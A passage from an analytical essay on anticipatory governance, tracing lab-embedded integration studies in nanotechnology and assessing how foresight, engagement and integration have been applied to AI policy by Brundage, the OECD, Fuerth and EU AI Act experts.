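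Fisher developed the procedure during a 33-month study. The Socio-Technical Integration Research project (STIR) then tested whether shorter visits would work in a wide range of laboratories. *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012) describes twenty studies by ten doctoral students. Each student joined two laboratories that did similar research in different places, usually different countries, and compared how the laboratories responded to outside pressure to consider the social side of their work. The students watched the scientists make decisions, told them what they had observed, and stayed to record any changes.

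The main tool was a regular, loosely structured conversation about a decision the scientist was facing. The student asked what goals, values, worries and other considerations were relevant to the decision, and what alternatives were available. Over repeated conversations, scientists tended to mention more considerations, some of them ethical or environmental, and to notice options they had overlooked or ruled out. Occasionally this led them to decide differently. Fisher and Guston encouraged the students not to present themselves as ethically enlightened, because scientists often feared that a visitor had come to enforce "ethics".

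Many scientists at first denied that they made decisions. The director of one genetics laboratory told Shannon Conley, a political scientist, that people there did not really make any. Later in her study, another member of the laboratory said at the end of the exercise, "I guess this really is a decision!"

### Evidence from the laboratories

One documented change was in how a researcher disposed of nanomaterials. Bastien Miorin, a political science student working alongside the core group of ten, discussed disposal with members of the researcher's environmental engineering laboratory in the United States. The researcher called the conversation "a waste of time" and dismissed the possibility that the public might be concerned. Soon afterward, he stopped putting nanomaterials in the municipal waste and called a laboratory meeting to decide whether they should count as hazardous. The meeting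 did not settle the question. He came to think such conversations were valuable even without an immediate result, because they could expose gaps in policy that only people working in a laboratory would notice.

The conversation probably caused this change, because the researcher had initially resisted it and had no obvious wish to please his visitor. The long-term effects are less clear. Looking back after a year and a half, the director of another laboratory found that some new habits had lasted and others had not. The director thought they lasted only when they related to what motivated a student's own research. If so, the method will be weakest where a social concern conflicts with a scientist's interests.

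Some changes helped the research directly. A scientist in Britain was studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. Tests of the wet cycle had found nothing. The idea of testing the dry cycle came up in one of the conversations, and when he tried it, the results were much more revealing.

Most of the changes Fisher and Guston describe adjusted work the laboratory had already chosen to do. The closest to an exception was a director's suggestion that it might be time to reconsider the group's research agenda. Critics who accuse the framework of complicity could reasonably point to this pattern. The design is also weak because both laboratories in each pair had an embedded researcher, so comparing them can show how local conditions matter but not what would have happened without one.

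*An assessment of engaged social science research in nanoscale science and engineering* (Radatz, Reinsborough and colleagues, 2019) later reviewed the Arizona center as a whole. It examined the merits of social research that both produces knowledge and helps natural scientists reflect on their work and respond to society's concerns. According to the paper, such research ultimately makes the research system "more socially robust". The review is a broader test than the handful of laboratory stories in the project's own reports, but it is not independent, because Guston and Fisher are among its five authors. It also emphasizes an intermediate outcome, since a laboratory can become more reflective without its technology turning out any better.

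The forum is one reason to take the lack of independence seriously. Its organizers judged the deliberation healthy, relying mainly on questionnaires and the panels' reports. Powell and colleagues, two of whom had no funding from the forum, found the dispute over environmental questions when they interviewed participants and read the transcripts.

### Why the three capacities form an ensemble

Guston's group calls the three capacities working together an "ensemble", and Guston explains how each supports the others. Foresight gives members of the public several concrete futures to discuss, as the scenes did at the forum. Engagement reveals public values, which an embedded researcher can bring into the laboratory. Integration builds the working relationships with scientists that scenario exercises depend on. The NanoFutures team had found it hard to recruit scientists without such relationships.

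The dispute over waste shows what combining engagement and integration could add. Miorin's researcher dismissed the idea that the public might worry about how his laboratory threw nanomaterials away. A visitor who knew the forum's reports could have told him that three of its panels had raised environmental concerns, especially about waste and toxicity. Fisher and Guston do not mention the forum in their account of the episode, and Guston's 2010 paper describes no case in which a forum recommendation changed what a laboratory did. So combining the two, though sensible, seems to have been more an intention than an established practice.

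The capacities can also pass on their weaknesses, as the complaint about the briefing's missing timeline suggests.

Guston offers a city-planning project in Phoenix as a working ensemble. Two of the center's researchers taught a graduate course on anticipatory governance for sustainability with the city's planning department. The project developed scenarios of how Phoenix might grow, consulted residents neighborhood by neighborhood, and brought ideas about emerging nanotechnologies into discussions of the long-term plan that state law requires of the city. Guston reports that the students learned a great deal and that the city got help it badly needed, but he does not identify anything in the plan that changed as a result.

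Phoenix still had an advantage over the forum because its planning department had a plan to write and could use the results. The Danish conferences have a similar advantage because they are linked to parliament. None of the three capacities provides such a link to a decision maker, and the forum suffered more from lacking one than from any shortage of foresight or integration. Guston recognized the problem. He wrote that the center's job was to demonstrate the methods, and he asked who would run a national forum "with the goal of directly influencing policy".

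He also argued that an ensemble needs large, long-term funding. It brings together scenario writers, survey researchers, facilitators and people who can work in a laboratory, and scientists need time to get used to them. The center's own experience supports this argument. According to CNS-ASU's *Annual Report for the Period October 1, 2008 to September 30, 2009*, the center's first assessment to link several methods, a study of nanotechnology and the brain, was still only close to completion four years after the center opened.

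In 2010 Guston warned that the program behind the center's grant was due to end and that no other country had reached the necessary scale. He took some hope from American universities, which had learned to commercialize their research after the Bayh-Dole Act authorized it in 1980. But universities had an incentive to change because they could expect income from licensing their patents. Guston had no comparable incentive to offer for anticipatory governance, and he listed finding one, and the political support to put it in place, among the framework's unsolved problems.

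## Anticipatory governance in AI policy

The most direct link between the framework and AI is Brundage's (2019) doctoral dissertation at Arizona State University, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which Guston supervised with Fisher on the committee. It assessed the AI field against four standards from responsible innovation: anticipation, inclusion, reflexivity (awareness of one's own assumptions) and responsiveness (acting differently as a result). Anticipation and inclusion correspond roughly to the framework's foresight and engagement. Integration is not one of the four standards, but Brundage draws on Fisher's account of laboratory decisions when he discusses reflexivity.

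### Brundage's assessment and experiments

In Brundage's view, AI governance in the late 2010s fell short on all four standards. Many people made predictions about AI, but they shared no method and seldom built on one another's work. He contrasted this with energy policy, where the US Energy Information Administration collects data on prices and supply, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a set procedure for gathering and comparing expert views. He acknowledged that climate change remains unsolved, but people who disagree about it at least have common scenarios to argue over. AI researchers had also missed developments in their own field. A 2005 collection of essays on the next 25 years of AI barely mentioned neural networks, which transformed the field from about 2012.

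On inclusion, Brundage criticized the White House's 2016 workshops on AI, two of which he attended, for consisting largely of lectures and questions and for including a narrow range of opinion. He preferred two public forums about asteroids that had informed NASA's planning. In these, a representative group of citizens studied prepared material, explored scenarios, and received anonymous written answers from experts, to reduce bias in how the citizens reacted. NASA also still had several options open, so these citizens had a chance to influence its plans, unlike the participants in the 2008 citizens' forum.

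Brundage then tried some methods himself. In February 2017 he and Shahar Avin, a researcher on existential risk, brought together about three dozen specialists in cybersecurity, counterterrorism, machine learning and other fields to discuss malicious uses of AI. The participants rated possible countermeasures for usefulness and practicality. A public report followed a year later.

In June 2017 Brundage held a scenario workshop in Oxford with 11 people. They listed uncertainties about AI's future and chose two that seemed important and open to influence: whether countries and companies would cooperate or compete, and whether governments would treat AI as a matter of security. Combining these gave four possible worlds, and a small group sketched each one. In one, governments imposed export controls and watched for secret "basement" projects. In another, they negotiated something like arms control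 because they considered AI dangerous. Brundage thought earlier discussions had often treated the two questions as one, as if a concern with security ruled out cooperation.

Brundage had expected participants to become less confident in their forecasts, but their average confidence barely changed, from 58.75 to 58.59 on a scale of 100. Some told him that they now considered a wider variety of scenarios. The group ran out of time before it could turn its sketches into full stories. It was also mostly white, male and expert, a narrowness that he had criticized elsewhere.

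Nine participants also completed surveys before and after. They largely agreed that AI research was mostly open at the time, but not on how open it should become. Three wanted it completely or mostly open, two an even mixture, and four mostly closed. Brundage accepts that nine people cannot represent a profession, but the result suggests that asking experts only when something will happen leaves out important disagreement about what should happen.

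Brundage studied OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a model that generates text, from inside the company. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, it warned that people could use it to mass-produce disinformation. The company published progressively larger versions over the following months and held back the largest until November. Brundage gives two reasons for this "staged release": early versions yielded information about risks and benefits, and the company avoided an irreversible step while it still knew little. Collingridge had recommended reversible choices on much the same grounds. But the protection ended within an hour of the final release, when a free website was already offering the full model to anyone with an internet connection. Brundage thinks the method suits models whose main advantage is their size, because few rivals can afford to copy them, and is less obviously useful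 for a new algorithm.

Brundage, who was trained by Guston and Fisher, co-wrote the announcement and a later study of the release. He had helped developers think through a technical decision as they made it, which is close to integration, but he was also assessing work in which he had a stake.

### The OECD's five elements

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published its own framework for the anticipatory governance of emerging technologies in 2024. In February 2025, *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) applied the framework's five elements to AI. These elements only partly match those of the Arizona version.

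| Arizona capacity | Nearest OECD element | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Strategic intelligence | The OECD adds monitoring of present harms |
| Engagement | Stakeholder engagement | One-way information counts as engagement |
| Integration | None | Developers examine their own work |
| None | Guiding values | Governments agree on principles in advance |
| None | Agile regulation | Regulators test rules and revise them |
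| None | International cooperation | Countries align definitions and standards |

AI policy has kept foresight more fully than the other parts of anticipatory governance. Since July 2023 an OECD expert group has reviewed literature, held discussions and consulted the public, and it identified 21 possible benefits of AI, 38 risks and 66 policy approaches. It then narrowed each list to priorities, a step that the Arizona team's test of plausibility could not support. But a heading such as "invasive surveillance" gives readers much less to argue with than a description of a device and how it works. Perset and colleagues also count expert timelines and trend extrapolation as foresight methods, so the OECD version combines foresight with the forecasting that Guston tried to avoid.

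The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, launched in November 2023, uses machine learning to find and classify reports of harm from AI in the international press. It misses harms that journalists do not notice, and Perset and colleagues concede that the record is probably incomplete and possibly unrepresentative. They planned to add outside submissions, court rulings and decisions by oversight bodies. The monitor could help governments notice mistakes sooner, which Collingridge considered essential and which also supports the resilience that Wildavsky favored. It provides little information about technologies that nobody has used yet.

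Engagement has lost more of its original meaning. Perset and colleagues divide it into three kinds: informative, consultative and collaborative. The informative kind includes websites, newsletters, webinars and reports. The OECD's *How anticipatory governance can lead to AI policies that stand the test*, a short summary of the approach, also mentions educating the public "through blog posts like this one". Guston's definition of engagement as a two-way exchange would exclude all of these, because none requires the organization to listen to anyone.

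The collaborative kind is a real exchange, but mainly among specialists. National officials make up most of the OECD's working party on AI governance, and its wider network consists of more than 400 experts from government, business, universities, trade unions and civil society. Perset and colleagues rightly say that officials should consult citizens only when the answers can still influence a decision. But their examples of citizens taking part, such as Polis, an online platform for public discussion, and Chatico, a virtual agent in Colombia, involve using AI to consult people about policy in general, not citizens deliberating about AI.

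Perset and colleagues keep integration as an aim. They want developers to build values into a system from the start and companies to look for possible harms early, when harms are easiest to prevent. They also recommend that companies consult the people a system may affect. But they don't describe a role for outsiders like Fisher's students, so a company following their advice would mostly question itself.

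Agile regulation connects the OECD version to people with legal power, which the Arizona ensemble lacked. The main example is the regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator waives certain rules so that a firm can test a product for a limited time, typically about six months. The regulator then uses what it learns to decide whether the rules need changing. Norway's data protection authority opened a sandbox for AI in 2020, and Singapore opened one for generative AI in 2023. However, regulators often lack technical staff and can admit only a few firms.

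International cooperation matters more for AI than it did for a program that mainly addressed American laboratories, because a developer can distribute a model worldwide at once. The OECD has a strong record of such cooperation. Forty-two countries adopted its AI principles in 2019, and the European Union, the United States and the United Nations have since used its definition of an AI system in laws or guidance. But that success, the incident monitor, the expert group and both sandboxes all came before the 2024 framework. Perset and colleagues mapped existing work onto the framework's five elements, so their paper shows that the framework can describe AI policy but doesn't show that it has changed any policy.

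### Fuerth's version for government

The OECD's emphasis on officials has a precedent outside Arizona. Leon Fuerth, a former national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore, used the term in 2009 for a reform of government itself. Fuerth's *Foresight and anticipatory governance* defines anticipatory governance as institutions, rules and norms for using foresight to reduce risk and respond to events earlier. It has four components: a foresight system, a network that connects foresight to policymaking, a feedback system and an open-minded culture.

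Fuerth worried mainly that governments ignored the foresight they already had. He noted that long-range studies by the US National Intelligence Council, some involving hundreds of scholars, seemed to have little effect on officials. To tie foresight to decisions, he proposed that every policy sent to the president come with a list of information to monitor, indicators of success chosen in advance, and periodic audits by an independent team. This proposal is more specific than Guston's framework about how to detect a mistake after a decision. But Fuerth gives citizens a much smaller role than Guston does, mostly as an audience whose support reformers need.

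Later writers have often treated the two versions as one. In *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, Verma and Williams (2025) propose a global body to study how the nuclear industry uses AI. They take four terms from Fuerth (hindsight, insight, topsight and prescience) and add public engagement. In Fuerth's paper, those four terms are the components of foresight alone, so the proposal's list of components omits his feedback system. The OECD framework seems closer to Fuerth than to Guston because it too starts from what governments need to know, but the resemblance does not prove that its drafters borrowed from him.

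### European law and the experts' doubts

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila et al., 2025) describes the European Union's AI Act (2024) as an attempt to put anticipatory principles into practice by making regulation "future-proof". The Act defines AI without naming particular techniques, bases its rules on how risky a use is, and lets officials amend parts of it without passing a new law. Even so, general-purpose models were hard to fit into this design before the Act was finished. One expert recalled that the original risk categories could not handle such models well, and that lawmakers dealt with them partly in separate provisions.

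Ojanen and colleagues surveyed opinion on this approach with a policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that aims to bring out disagreements among experts, whereas an ordinary Delphi tries to reduce them. They invited 203 specialists in 2024. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, for a total of 29 different people. The first round asked how likely and how desirable various developments were, and the second concentrated on policy options. Respondents explained their scores in writing. Most were academics, policymakers or staff of think tanks and campaign groups. Only two people from industry took part in the first round and one in the second.

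About four in five respondents thought AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. Some 86% considered strong global institutions for AI desirable by 2030, but only 28% thought them likely. Respondents also considered new forms of citizen participation, such as citizen panels, more desirable than likely. When they had to rank their priorities, they put citizen participation last, although several had praised it in their comments. One of them explained that the first task was to create decision-making bodies that citizens' views "could feed into", which was also the lesson of the 2008 forum.

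A third of the panel thought the AI Act's risk-based approach would probably hold up over time, a quarter thought it would not, and the rest were undecided. A majority wanted the EU to regulate computing power and chips directly, but a fifth disagreed. Respondents disagreed about whether international cooperation should focus on the safety of the most advanced models. Some feared long-term catastrophe, while others thought this concern distracted from concentrated power and present harms.

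Respondents agreed much more on what would keep the law up to date. Eighty-four percent rated resources for enforcement as important. Sandboxes, which Perset and colleagues feature prominently, came last of six options at 50%. With so few respondents, one person's answer changes a figure by about five points, and a panel with more people from industry might have rated sandboxes and standards higher. But the emphasis on enforcement is plausible regardless of who is on the panel, because regulators who are allowed to update a rule can't do so without staff.

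Political commitment may be the weaker point, because anticipating a technology does not protect a law from a change in political priorities. In 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. Ojanen and colleagues warn that it could remove some of the tools needed for enforcement.

### How far the nanotechnology model fits AI

Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues (2021), in *Good governance as a response to discontents*, examined 49 AI policy documents from 2016 to 2018 and concluded that the policy debate had made little use of experience with earlier technologies. One European Parliament document denied that the internet or mobile phones could serve as a starting point.

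In The Conversation, the comparison between nanotechnology and AI is defended by a group that includes Andrew Maynard, who co-chaired a US government working group on nanotechnology's health and environmental effects. They argue that broad consultation laid the foundation for nanotechnology to thrive, and that AI policy has been more exclusive, with the White House favoring company executives and the Senate favoring technical experts. The contrast in who was consulted is fair, but it is harder to accept that consultation made nanotechnology thrive. Nanotechnology might have gone well without it, and the Arizona center's largest public exercise had no visible effect on policy.

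Differences in funding are the first obstacle to applying the nanotechnology model to AI. Laboratories that took federal nanotechnology funds came under a program that the 2003 act required to consider social questions. Companies build the most advanced AI systems, largely with private capital, so conditions on research grants do not apply to them. Governments can still use licensing, liability and procurement. Public investors also have some influence. Perset and colleagues report that in 2023 Norway's $1.4 trillion wealth fund announced that it would ask AI companies in its portfolio to show how they manage risks.

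Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, suggests that public action should begin with investment. In his account, finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure determines what AI systems can do, and those abilities may or may not produce economic value. Governance should therefore examine who gets capital and computing power before other organizations come to depend on them and lock-in follows. The argument is conceptual and has no supporting data, but it fits Collingridge's warning about large, expensive systems. It could also support a modern counterpart to the 2003 act, in which a government that funds a national computing center requires its users to work with social scientists, though companies with their own data centers could decline to use it.

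AI's uses are also hard to anticipate because it has no fixed purpose. The Arizona team could write a scene about a disease detector because the device had one main function. A language model can write poetry, software or propaganda, and Brundage concludes that nobody can foresee every use. Participants in his workshop on malicious uses expected AI to generate convincing fake media, but they did not foresee that people would paste celebrities' faces into pornographic videos, which began before the workshop's report was finished. He recommends anticipating the underlying abilities, such as recognizing or generating images, and then considering how people might use them. This seems a sensible change to the method, and nanotechnology needed something similar because it also had many applications. But a list of abilities leaves out the social setting, where most of the ethical questions arise.

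Speed is the biggest practical problem. One expert surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues noted that the AI Act took several years to draft and that many people still considered it rushed. Anticipation exercises are also slow, as the Arizona center found, and the results of the European Delphi were published about a year and a half after it was conducted.

An exercise that describes current AI models may be out of date before its report appears. This is a bigger problem for occasional large studies than for the capacity Guston had in mind, a permanent group of citizens and researchers with an established relationship who could meet again whenever the models changed. Such a group would need funding even between meetings.
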